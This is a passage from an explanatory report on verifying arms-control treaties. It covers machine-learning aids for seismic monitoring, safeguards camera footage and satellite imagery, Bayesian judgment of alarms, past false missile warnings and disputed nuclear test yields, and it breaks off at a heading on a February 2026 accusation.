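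Since January 2018 analysts have been able to press a button, after their first pass through the standard list, and see the additional events that NET-VISA has formed. Over the 13 months from July 2018, NET-VISA's list contained 86 per cent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, while the standard list contained 70 per cent. NET-VISA was hardly better at avoiding false events, since 53 per cent of those on its list had no match in the bulletin, against 56 per cent for the standard software. The comparison makes both programs look somewhat better than they are, because the analysts had built the bulletin from their output, but NET-VISA clearly misses fewer events.

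The button did not change the automatic lists, so analysts still had to find the events missing from them. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that scanning still added about 17 to 21 per cent of events, mostly below magnitude 4, and recommended building NET-VISA into the automatic processing. In 2025 Working Group B, where member states' technical experts oversee the verification system, agreed to make NET-VISA's list the new starting point for analysts. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records the approval but not the switch.

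The earlier version updated itself every week from the last 60 days of reviewed events. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes training the approved version on five to ten years of data and then leaving it unchanged for a year or more, to make its results more consistent. A few weeks of aftershocks will no longer change what the program treats as normal, but it will take longer to adjust when a station gets new instruments.

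The switch will also remove a useful check. Today Global Association makes the list, and when the analyst presses a button, NET-VISA may find events that Global Association missed. Once NET-VISA makes the list, pressing the same button will add little. The Centre could keep Global Association running to do the second search.

### Where to set the threshold

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues tested whether software could discard false events from the first list before anyone saw them. For each event, they calculated how well the detections and non-detections matched what physics predicts for an event of that size and place. They trained several classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to separate real events from false ones. Because missing a real event is worse than reviewing a false one, they set every classifier's threshold so that it lost 5 per cent of the real events. The table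 gives the share of false events each classifier removed in a year of data not used for training.

| What the classifier used | False events removed |
|---|---|
| Depth, magnitude and number of stations | 30% |
| The same, plus how well the recorded waves fitted | 35% |
| The same, plus how well the pattern of silent and recording stations fitted | 59% |
| A random forest using only which stations recorded the event | 64% |
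| A random forest using all of these | 72% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is hard to explain. The first three classifiers add up a few weighted scores, so an analyst can see which score caused an event to be discarded. Cohen and colleagues want this transparency because they think treaty-monitoring software should not discard an event without an explanation.

The test year had 61,658 events on the first list. If about 42 per cent were real, as in the whole data set, then the best explainable classifier left analysts some 4,500 more false events than the most accurate one, or about 12 a day. That extra work seems acceptable in return for being able to explain the classifier's decisions. The 5 per cent loss is harder to accept, because it comes to about 1,300 real events a year, and a state trying to hide a small test would want its explosion to be among them.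 Cohen and colleagues partly guarded against this by leaving location out of the final classifier, since a cheat could use a rule that made some regions less suspect to choose where to test. However, they kept magnitude, which a cheat would also try to keep low.

The loss matters much less if analysts make the final decision. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a preprint on the same approach, suggests using the score to support analysts. When analysts kept an event that had scored badly, the low score often helped reveal a fault in the data. This use would save less time, because somebody would still look at every event.

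Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. When the developers of NET-VISA chose how many days of past data to train the program on, they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. A ministry might reasonably choose a ratio of a hundred, because small events can matter a great deal, as the dispute over June 2020 showed. But that would give more false events to analysts who are already behind. The right ratio also depends on how rare real breaches are.

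### Reviewing camera footage

Safeguards cameras watch spent fuel ponds, reactor halls and stores, and most of their footage shows nothing moving. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, reported in October 2022 that the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 of these cameras, running around the clock. Inspectors review the footage to confirm that nobody has removed nuclear material or misused the plant. The agency was then building its next generation of review software around AI, but its public descriptions of this work give no error rates.

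*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool for Euratom inspectors, who check nuclear material across the European Union alongside IAEA inspectors. The tool marks times when relevant activity may have taken place, and in one six-month period it cut the events for close manual review from 700 to 11. Inspectors examine what it marks and decide what it means. They also train the models themselves, quickly and on limited data because of strict security rules, and then test them at length with the Commission's scientists. Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU.

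The Joint Research Centre adds that the tool still detects every relevant event. The Centre does not say how many such events the tests contained, so the claim is hard to judge. If a plant moves fuel only a dozen times in six months, catching all twelve proves little because the sample is so small, as with North Korea's six tests.

The risk is greatest where the footage differs from the training data. Cranes and casks differ between plants, and an operator may change the lighting or start using a new type of container. *Enhancing Classification Reliability With Anomaly Detection*, a study of software for continuous seismic recordings, describes the general problem. No training set covers everything that a continuous stream of data will contain, and an ordinary classifier cannot label a signal as unknown, so it puts an unfamiliar signal into one of its existing categories. A camera model with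 the categories "relevant" and "nothing happening" would have to put a new kind of cask into one of them.

Inspectors can find such failures by also watching some of what the model left out. The Institute of Mine Seismology, a commercial service that analyses mine tremors for mine owners, checks a tenth of its data every working day. Its checkers begin with large events and those that triggered an automatic warning, then fill the rest of the quota with a random selection of accepted and rejected events.

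In the Euratom example the model left out 689 events. Suppose inspectors watched a random tenth of those. If one of the 689 showed a diversion, they would have a one in ten chance of seeing it. If the model should have marked 5 per cent of the 689, the sample would contain at least one of those missed events about 97 times in 100. Random sampling is therefore likely to reveal that a model regularly overlooks relevant activity, but unlikely to catch a particular diversion. To improve the odds of catching one, inspectors could also watch the omitted events from days when fuel was due to move and from the first weeks after anyone had shifted a camera.

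The test-ban analysts go much further than sampling and search the recordings for missed events every day. They can do this because a missed tremor produces leftover detections, which show them where to look. Footage that a model has passed over has no such markers, and watching all of it again would cancel the saving.

### Searching satellite images

The plan for counting bombers from orbit would use the two main kinds of image search, object detection to find and identify the aircraft and change detection to pick out tracks on the ground. Change detection is especially useful for arms control in general because it can flag a new tunnel entrance or a new building beside a declared plant even if the software can't identify it. The IAEA uses commercial images to check states' declarations, plan inspections and look for undeclared activity.

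Measurements of how well the software does this in practice are hard to find. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, argues that the technology is mature and that American intelligence agencies are slow to adopt it, but offers examples rather than error rates or hours saved. Pierson knows the work first-hand as a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government. The best example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using software to find objects in drone video. Pierson credits its success to its narrow scope and to engineers who kept correcting the models against live missions.

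Most analysts still scan images by hand, according to Pierson, who blames institutions and professional habits more than the technology. Pierson also describes technical obstacles. A model needs many labelled images of its target and of things that resemble it, but agencies keep their images in separate compartments that developers often cannot access. Before analysts can use a model for the most exacting work, someone has to test it across different sensors, conditions and dates, and test it again as adversaries modify their equipment. In arms control, there may be only one example of what the analyst most wants to find, since a state builds few enrichment plants and a secret one may not look like any of them.

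An analyst who checks only the places the software has marked will tend to find more of what the model already recognises. Pierson wants software to make the first pass and people to interpret the results, as in the better uses of AI in radiology. That is reasonable for known bases, where the analyst has a long series of earlier images and can judge whether a mark makes sense. To search a whole country for an unfamiliar facility, an inspectorate would also need people to examine some unmarked areas, and tips from other sources to direct them.

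### Who may change the software

NET-VISA took 16 years to go from first proposal to Working Group B's approval. In that time the CTBTO ran it on a full year of old data, had analysts try it on a few days' events, and then ran it alongside the existing program for years. Replacing the analysts' display software, which has become difficult to maintain, is moving at a similar pace. Experts from 25 national data centres commented on a test version of the new software, according to the CTBTO. In *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data*, Arnal, Zachar and colleagues expect its development to last until 2028.

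Pierson complains about this sort of caution in the American agencies, where approval procedures freeze a model while conditions change. Euratom instead lets inspectors train models for their own use. They can adapt a model quickly when a plant changes, but the people who want the saving also help to decide whether the model is good enough, and they may come to trust it too readily. To help prevent this, the inspectorate could keep a fixed archive of footage that people have already reviewed in full and run every new version on it. Somebody outside the review team could then compare the results before the version goes into use.

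One reason to control software changes closely is that they can look like changes in activity. In the eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA formed 3,188 events over 15 months, while the older program formed 1,478. Worldwide, NET-VISA formed only 1.16 times as many events as the older program. The extra events in the eastern Mediterranean seem to come mainly from NET-VISA's greater use of an auxiliary station on Crete, though nobody has confirmed this. An analyst who compared tremors near a suspected test site before and after such a switch could easily mistake the effect of the new software for a change in the state's activity. The record of each event therefore has to include the version of the software that formed it.

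The network also changes, even when the software does not. Stations break down, storms raise the background noise, and a large earthquake can hide a small explosion for hours. The Centre therefore calculates the smallest event the network could detect at each location. *Interactive event detection assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kvaerna, 2025) describes hourly maps of the average and worst-case values, which member states have been able to consult for years. The Centre has begun to run a newer version internally, which works in ten-second steps. A government that finds nothing in the bulletin for a given night can use such a map to check whether the network could have recorded a small explosion at the place and time in question.

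## Working out what an alarm is worth

A map of the network's sensitivity helps a government decide how much to infer from an empty bulletin. When software raises an alarm, the government needs to know how likely the alarm is to indicate a breach. That depends partly on how accurate the software is and partly on the base rate, the share of cases the software examines that are real breaches.

### From an alarm to a probability

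Suppose an inspectorate monitors 1,000 sites, two of which are in breach. Its software raises an alarm at 95 per cent of sites in breach and at 5 per cent of compliant sites. On average, that gives 1.9 alarms at the two sites in breach and 49.9 at the 998 compliant ones, or about 52 in all. An analyst who picks one of these alarms at random has about a 4 per cent chance of picking a real one (1.9 divided by 51.8).

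The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. The probability of a breach, given an alarm, is the share of all alarms that come from breaches. With B for a breach, A for an alarm and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)]

Here P(B) is the base rate of 0.002, P(A | B) is the detection rate of 0.95, and P(A | not B) is the false alarm rate of 0.05.

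The sum is easier to do by hand using odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a breach at any one site are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. The alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The new odds are 19 to 499, a probability of about 4 per cent. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. It measures how strong the alarm is as evidence, and it stays at 19 whether breaches are common or rare.

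The absence of an alarm is also evidence. About 948 sites raise no alarm, and they include an average of 0.1 breaches, so the chance that a particular quiet site is in breach falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,500. That can reassure a neighbour worried about one site. But the software still has about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two breaches, which should worry an inspectorate that has to vouch for all 1,000 sites.

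### Adding another sensor

If another sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm at the site, and its errors are independent of the software's, the odds of a breach rise by a further factor of 19, to 361 to 499, a probability of about 42 per cent. A third such alarm raises them to 6,859 to 499, or about 93 per cent. If the added sensor could have detected a breach but raises no alarm, the odds instead fall by a factor of 19, which returns the analyst to the base rate.

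The multiplication is valid only if a false alarm from one sensor does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two programs that examine the same photograph may both mistake a water tower for part of a reactor. If the second program always repeats the first, its alarm is certain once the first has raised one, whether or not there is a breach. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability of a breach stays at 4 per cent however many such programs agree.

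Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the added sensor raises an alarm at half of the sites where the software has raised a false one, whereas an independent sensor would do so at a twentieth of them. The added sensor's likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and its alarm raises the probability from 4 per cent to only 7 per cent.

An analyst therefore has to ask what could make both sources wrong at once. They may share a satellite, a supplier of training images or a human informant. Two newspapers may have copied the same story. Sources can also miss the same violation, because a state that clears a building before an inspection hides the evidence from both the inspectors and the camera on the wall.

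An inspectorate that acted only when all three independent sensors raised an alarm would almost never act on a false alarm, but it would catch 86 per cent of breaches instead of the 95 per cent it would catch with a single sensor.

### Moving the threshold

Most detection software gives each case a score, and someone chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The table shows the results that four choices would produce with the same software and the same 1,000 sites, assuming that the scores of compliant sites and of sites in breach follow two bell curves of equal width.

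| Share of breaches detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of missing at least one of the two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 167 | 1% | 2% |
| 95% | 50 | 4% | 10% |
| 80% | 7 | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.5 on average | 67% | 75% |

In the bottom row, two alarms in three are real, which would help an analyst tired of false alarms. It would help a state with something to hide even more, because its violations would be less likely to trigger an alarm.

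Whether to review an alarm depends on the probability of a breach and on how much worse a miss is than a wasted review. If a miss is R times as bad, a review is justified when the probability of a breach is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). At the ratio of ten that NET-VISA's developers used, the threshold is about 9 per cent, so a lone alarm that indicates a 4 per cent probability would not justify a review. At a ratio of a hundred, the threshold is about 1 per cent and the same alarm would justify one.

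An accusation requires a much higher probability. A ministry that thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as staying silent about a real breach should make one only if the probability of a breach is above 80 per cent. The same 4 per cent probability can justify ordering a satellite image but is far too low for a public accusation.

### What the IAEA's planning figures promise

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency has traditionally aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of that much of the most sensitive material, and for as little as 20 per cent in some less sensitive cases. It has tried to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less.

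These figures decide how much work inspectors do. Imagine a store with 200 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. To divert 8 kilograms a state would have to empty four of them. If inspectors measure n cans chosen at random, out of N in the store, and accept a probability β of missing all d of the empty ones, they need approximately

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

A 90 per cent chance of detection (β = 0.1) requires 88 cans, and a 20 per cent chance (β = 0.8) requires 11.

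The 90 per cent figure applies only when the state has taken four whole cans and the instruments can recognise an empty one. If the state takes a single can, inspectors who measure 88 of the 200 have a 44 per cent chance of finding out. The figure does not apply to plutonium from an undeclared plant, because that plutonium was never in the store. It is also not the probability that a state is honest when inspectors find nothing wrong, which depends on the base rate of cheating as well.

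Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder are harder to check, because inspectors have to compare measurements of what went in and what came out. A plant that processes 800 kilograms a year might measure it with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 8 kilograms. To hold false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kilograms. A diversion of 8 kilograms would then raise an alarm only about one time in four. Detecting it 90 per cent of the time would require an error of less than 3 kilograms, and where a plant cannot achieve that, the agency has to rely more heavily on seals and cameras.

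If inspectors ran a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate on one honest plant every month, they would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Partly for this reason, an unexplained shortfall leads to an inquiry but does not settle it. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA offers governments "credible assurances" that states are keeping their commitments, and accepts that absolute assurance is not possible.

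### Where a base rate comes from

The rate of two breaches in 1,000 was invented, and real inspectorates have no agreed figure to replace it. Since 1991 the IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 185 members without nuclear weapons, so the Board has made such a finding against roughly 3 per cent of them. Over 35 years, that is about one finding per 1,000 states per year. But a secret programme lasts longer than a year. If the typical one lasted ten, about 1 per cent of states would be in breach at any given time.

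If the software is 95 per cent accurate, the probability that a single alarm is correct is about 39 per cent with the first base rate, 2 per cent with the second and 16 per cent with the third. The third suits the question of whether a state is in breach today, but the ten-year figure it uses is a guess.

The count of six is also debatable. The glossary defines non-compliance as any violation of a state's safeguards agreement. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it, which fits that definition, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance. The count also excludes any programmes that nobody has discovered.

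Monitoring also changes the base rate of breaches. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, and better detection to deter them more, though it calls the effect essentially non-quantifiable. If the IAEA is right, better sensors may make breaches rarer, which would offset some of the increase in each alarm's value.

Analysts will therefore disagree about the base rate in good faith. The next table shows how much this matters for sensors that detect 95 per cent of breaches, raise false alarms at 5 per cent of compliant sites and make independent errors.

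| Breaches per 1,000 sites | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 3% | 41% |
| 2 | 4% | 42% | 93% |
| 20 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 100 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |

An analyst who starts from a base rate of 2 in 1,000 and a colleague who starts from 100 in 1,000 are 64 percentage points apart after one alarm and 7 points apart after three. When a dispute is about the base rate, collecting more independent evidence usually helps more than arguing.

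Analysts can often leave the dispute over the base rate open. If a 1 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify a review, a single alarm justifies one in three of the four rows, and only somebody who starts from 1 in 10,000 would decide against it. Where the decision does depend on the base rate, the analysts can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. One alarm makes a breach more likely than not only for somebody who already thought that more than 5 per cent of such sites were in breach. It is more useful for a minister to argue about whether 5 per cent is plausible for this state than about a single blended probability.

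The written assessment should give the strength of the alarm and the base rate separately. It also helps if analysts write down the base rate before they see the alarm, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one that supports a conclusion they have already reached. Writing it down also helps prevent them from counting evidence twice. If an analyst sets a high base rate because a state has been buying suspicious equipment, the analyst should not count those purchases again as new evidence.

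### Three false warnings of missile attack

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have had to judge alarms very quickly, with a very low base rate of real attacks. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine would have taken less. Analysts of treaty compliance usually have days or months. Three of the officers' false alarms show the value of independent evidence.

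The American system used satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile itself. A false signal such as a glint of sunlight can look like rocket exhaust to a satellite, but it will not also look like a missile on radar. The computers of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent results to other command posts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Officers raised only four events to the next level, which includes the most senior commanders. None reached the level that includes the president, and none was an attack.

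On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The same attack appeared on displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, but the three posts agreed only because they were showing the same data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute they had noticed that it did not match the displays. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected nothing coming from the sea.

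Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, records that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off in the meantime. According to a later Archive posting, NORAD itself took eight minutes to reach its conclusion.

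The displays had been showing a simulated attack, meant for a test, that had entered the live system. Investigators never fully established how it got there. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that they could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate test computer and been refused. It got one afterwards, for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. The Soviet Union had already had the same kind of accident in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting official and higher command centres received an alarm of an attack from China.

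A faulty chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, puts the count at 2,020 after six minutes. The Pentagon's display showed nothing until the twelfth minute, then 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

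Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no missiles. The officers could also see that no satellite or radar had reported a launch, that the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and that the command posts were receiving different figures. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, although the alert lasted about half an hour. The posts received different figures only by luck. If the chip had written the same twos into every message, the figures would have matched, as they had in November, and would have seemed to confirm an attack.

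NORAD then added a program to catch the error, but it failed when the fault recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD also gave the test messages a new format. As an interim change, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Bayes' rule supports this concern, because an officer who learns from experience that nearly every alarm is false is right about the probabilities and may therefore react too slowly to a real one.

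The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is less well documented. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, hardly any official records are available and the story comes mainly from memoirs and interviews. On the night of 26 September, a new satellite system's computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. It reported five launches in all, according to *Stanislav Petrov*, the National Park Service's short biography of the lieutenant colonel on duty. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically.

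Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They then looked at the satellite's pictures, which did not confirm a launch. This check was partly independent, because the pictures came from the same satellite but the crew viewed them directly instead of relying on the program's interpretation. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that ground radars showed no missiles. This would have meant little at first, because the radars could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon.

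Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that the Americans would hardly start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the new system was known to give false alarms. He reported that the alarm was false. A commission later concluded that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Accounts of that night often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks they somewhat exaggerate the danger, because Soviet commanders would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and their procedures normally required them to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. The episode is still a good example of how to judge an alarm, and not only because Petrov turned out to be right. A duty officer who relied only on the equipment checks would have had good reason to believe the computer.

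In all three cases people could examine the sensors' readings separately from the computer's result, but that may become harder. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Pentagon plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. This could reduce false alarms. But a single combined score can hide that one sensor gives a strong signal while another has detected nothing, which is what officers most needed to know in 1979 and 1980. Software that combines evidence about a suspected treaty breach has the same weakness unless it also shows what each source contributed.

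More time helps compliance analysts if they use it to collect a different kind of evidence, but it also helps a state that wants to remove evidence. In the invented case of the Calder tremor, records from ten more seismic stations would make it more certain that an explosion took place, but would hardly help to show whether it was nuclear, because a large chemical blast sends out very similar waves. If a filter caught a radioactive gas typical of nuclear explosions a week later, that would be more useful than all ten records.

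## Identifying an ambiguous event: three nuclear test disputes

Seismic records can often show that a tremor was an explosion, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Estimates of yield also depend on comparisons with other explosions, which may have taken place in very different rock. Since the 1980s, the United States has accused or suspected the Soviet Union, Russia and China of illegal tests on the basis of such comparisons. Later evidence undermined the charges against the Soviet Union and Russia, while the charge against China remains unresolved.

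### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts first calculate the location from the times at which waves reached different stations. A tremor beneath a test site deserves a closer look, while one beneath a busy quarry was probably caused by routine blasting. The location may be accurate to within about ten kilometres if there are stations on all sides, but it can be wrong by a hundred if there is only one.

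Depth can rule out an explosion. Nobody has drilled much deeper than 12 kilometres, so a tremor 40 kilometres down is an earthquake. Analysts measure depth by timing an echo, the part of the first wave that travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and arrives just after the direct wave. The delay is about nine seconds for a source 30 kilometres down, but for a source one kilometre down it is less than half a second, and the two waves blur together. Even a reliable shallow reading would not show that the event was an explosion, because many earthquakes are shallow.

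Analysts often have no real measurement of a small tremor's depth. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) mentions a tremor in western China on 22 June 2020 that the US Geological Survey listed at magnitude 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometres. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) takes what is almost certainly the same tremor from the test-ban network's bulletin, which lists a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. Agencies commonly enter a standard depth, usually 10 kilometres or zero, when the data do not fix one.

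When a seismic source is shallow, analysts use its waves to help judge whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock in their direction of travel, arrive before S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong P waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong S waves. Analysts therefore measure the ratio of P to S. For larger events they also compare the P waves with the slow waves that travel along the surface, which are weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake with equally strong P waves. Below about magnitude 4 the surface waves are usually too faint to measure, so analysts rely mainly on the ratio of P to S.

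No single P-to-S ratio separates explosions from earthquakes everywhere, because rock absorbs S waves more than P waves, and some rock absorbs far more than other rock. Analysts need recordings of earlier earthquakes and explosions in the same area, made at the same stations, and they have both for Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. After a magnitude 4.8 tremor near the site in February 2022, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that recordings from central Asia looked more like those of earlier local earthquakes than those of China's old nuclear tests.

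Mine blasts are explosions too, but miners usually fire rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a regular pattern in the record. A single charge fired all at once leaves no such pattern. Miners also tend to blast during working hours and at the same pits.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the yield of an explosion, analysts use a formula of the form

m = a + b × log Y

where m is the magnitude measured from P waves, Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT) and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope b is about 0.75, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about three quarters of a unit to the magnitude. The constant a depends on the site. For the main Soviet test area, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, seismologists settled on about 4.45. For hard rock in Nevada the figure is lower by roughly 0.35, or about 4.10. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and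 soaks up P waves, while the mantle beneath Kazakhstan is older and colder and lets them through, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude at the Soviet site.

Magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, so a small difference in the formula's constant makes a large difference to the estimated yield. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9. A 150-kiloton explosion at Shagan River has a magnitude of about 6.08, for which the Nevada formula would give a yield of 440 kilotons.

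The same problem arises with North Korea's largest test, at a site where nobody outside the country knows the true yields. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017), a first estimate by the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests worldwide, put the magnitude at 5.8 and the yield at 120 kilotons. For the same magnitude, the Shagan River formula gives 63 kilotons and the Nevada formula gives 185.

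### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. To address the calibration problem, its protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test areas and disclose the yields of two past explosions in each area, but only after ratification. Neither side had ratified the treaty when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Michael Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, describes it as stuck in the Senate in those years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Those arguments thus blocked the exchange of data that could have removed the doubt about Soviet yields.

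The largest explosions at Shagan River had magnitudes of around 6.1. The Nevada formula gives a yield of well over 400 kilotons for that magnitude, and the later Soviet formula gives about 160. American analysts knew that the two sites differed and allowed for it, so the dispute was about the size of the correction. A partial correction can still leave a large error. If the true difference is 0.35 magnitude units and the analyst subtracts only 0.2, the estimate for a 150-kiloton test is nearly 240 kilotons.

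In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The report described the evidence as ambiguous, but the administration repeated the charge in later years. The charge drew a legal conclusion from seismic estimates, but a yield slightly above the treaty's limit was not necessarily a violation. Weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

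Seismic yield estimates also vary from one explosion to the next, even when the formula is right. If the Soviet Union had fired a long series of tests at exactly 150 kilotons, an unbiased formula would have put about half of them over the limit. A few high readings were therefore weak evidence of cheating, and a better test was whether the whole series was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that it was. Seismologists had also begun to estimate yields from Lg waves, which travel through the crust and so largely avoid the difference in the mantle. Lg readings from different stations agreed to within a few hundredths of a magnitude unit.

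Both governments then agreed to measure each other's explosions on site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Shagan River for a Soviet test on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the Americans calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without any assumption about the mantle. Each side could then check its seismic formula against an explosion of measured yield at the other's site.

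The experiments prepared the way for a new protocol with on-site measurements, and the treaty came into force in December 1990, 16 years after its signature. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out some 300 more underground tests in those years. A wrong constant was only one reason for the delay, but the charge of cheating rested on it. Better analysis of the same distant recordings could only narrow the argument, because testing the constant directly required a measurement beside the bomb.

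### A tremor off Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia keeps its nuclear test site. American analysts were already watching the site because they had noticed activity there. Late that month, officials in Washington said that an event with explosive characteristics had occurred near the test range. Russia replied that it was an earthquake.

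The suspicion rested on a poorly located tremor and unexplained activity on the ground. Each made the other look more suspicious, but neither was strong evidence by itself, and they would support each other only if the tremor had come from the test site. Analysts who added recordings from more stations placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor followed from the same area about four hours later, as aftershocks often do.

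The ratio of P to S waves supported the same conclusion. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, and a colleague compared the 1997 tremor, as recorded by a station at Kevo in northern Finland, with the station's recording of the last Soviet nuclear test, on Novaya Zemlya in 1990. Relative to their P waves, the S waves from the tremor were much stronger than those from the explosion.

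In November 1997 the CIA released the conclusions of a panel of outside experts, who judged that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. They did not say that it was certainly an earthquake, because the seismic data alone could not rule out some other kind of explosion. This was a careful conclusion, since the government's question was whether Russia had tested a weapon, and the panel could answer it from the tremor's location without identifying the source.

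The mistake lasted about 11 weeks. During that time President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate, which rejected it two years later by 51 votes to 48. SWP lists the difficulty of verifying a ban in Russia and China among the senators' reasons. Nobody can say how many votes the Kara Sea tremor influenced.

Independent monitors also mislocate events. After an accident at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, NORSAR reported signs of a second explosion. The Moscow Times' *Norway Nuclear Monitor Backtracks on Theory of Second Russia Blast* (2019) reports that the foundation examined more data and said later that month that the signal might have come from mining in Finland. NORSAR lost little by withdrawing a tentative reading, but a government finds it much harder to withdraw a public accusation against another government.

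### The accusation of February 2026

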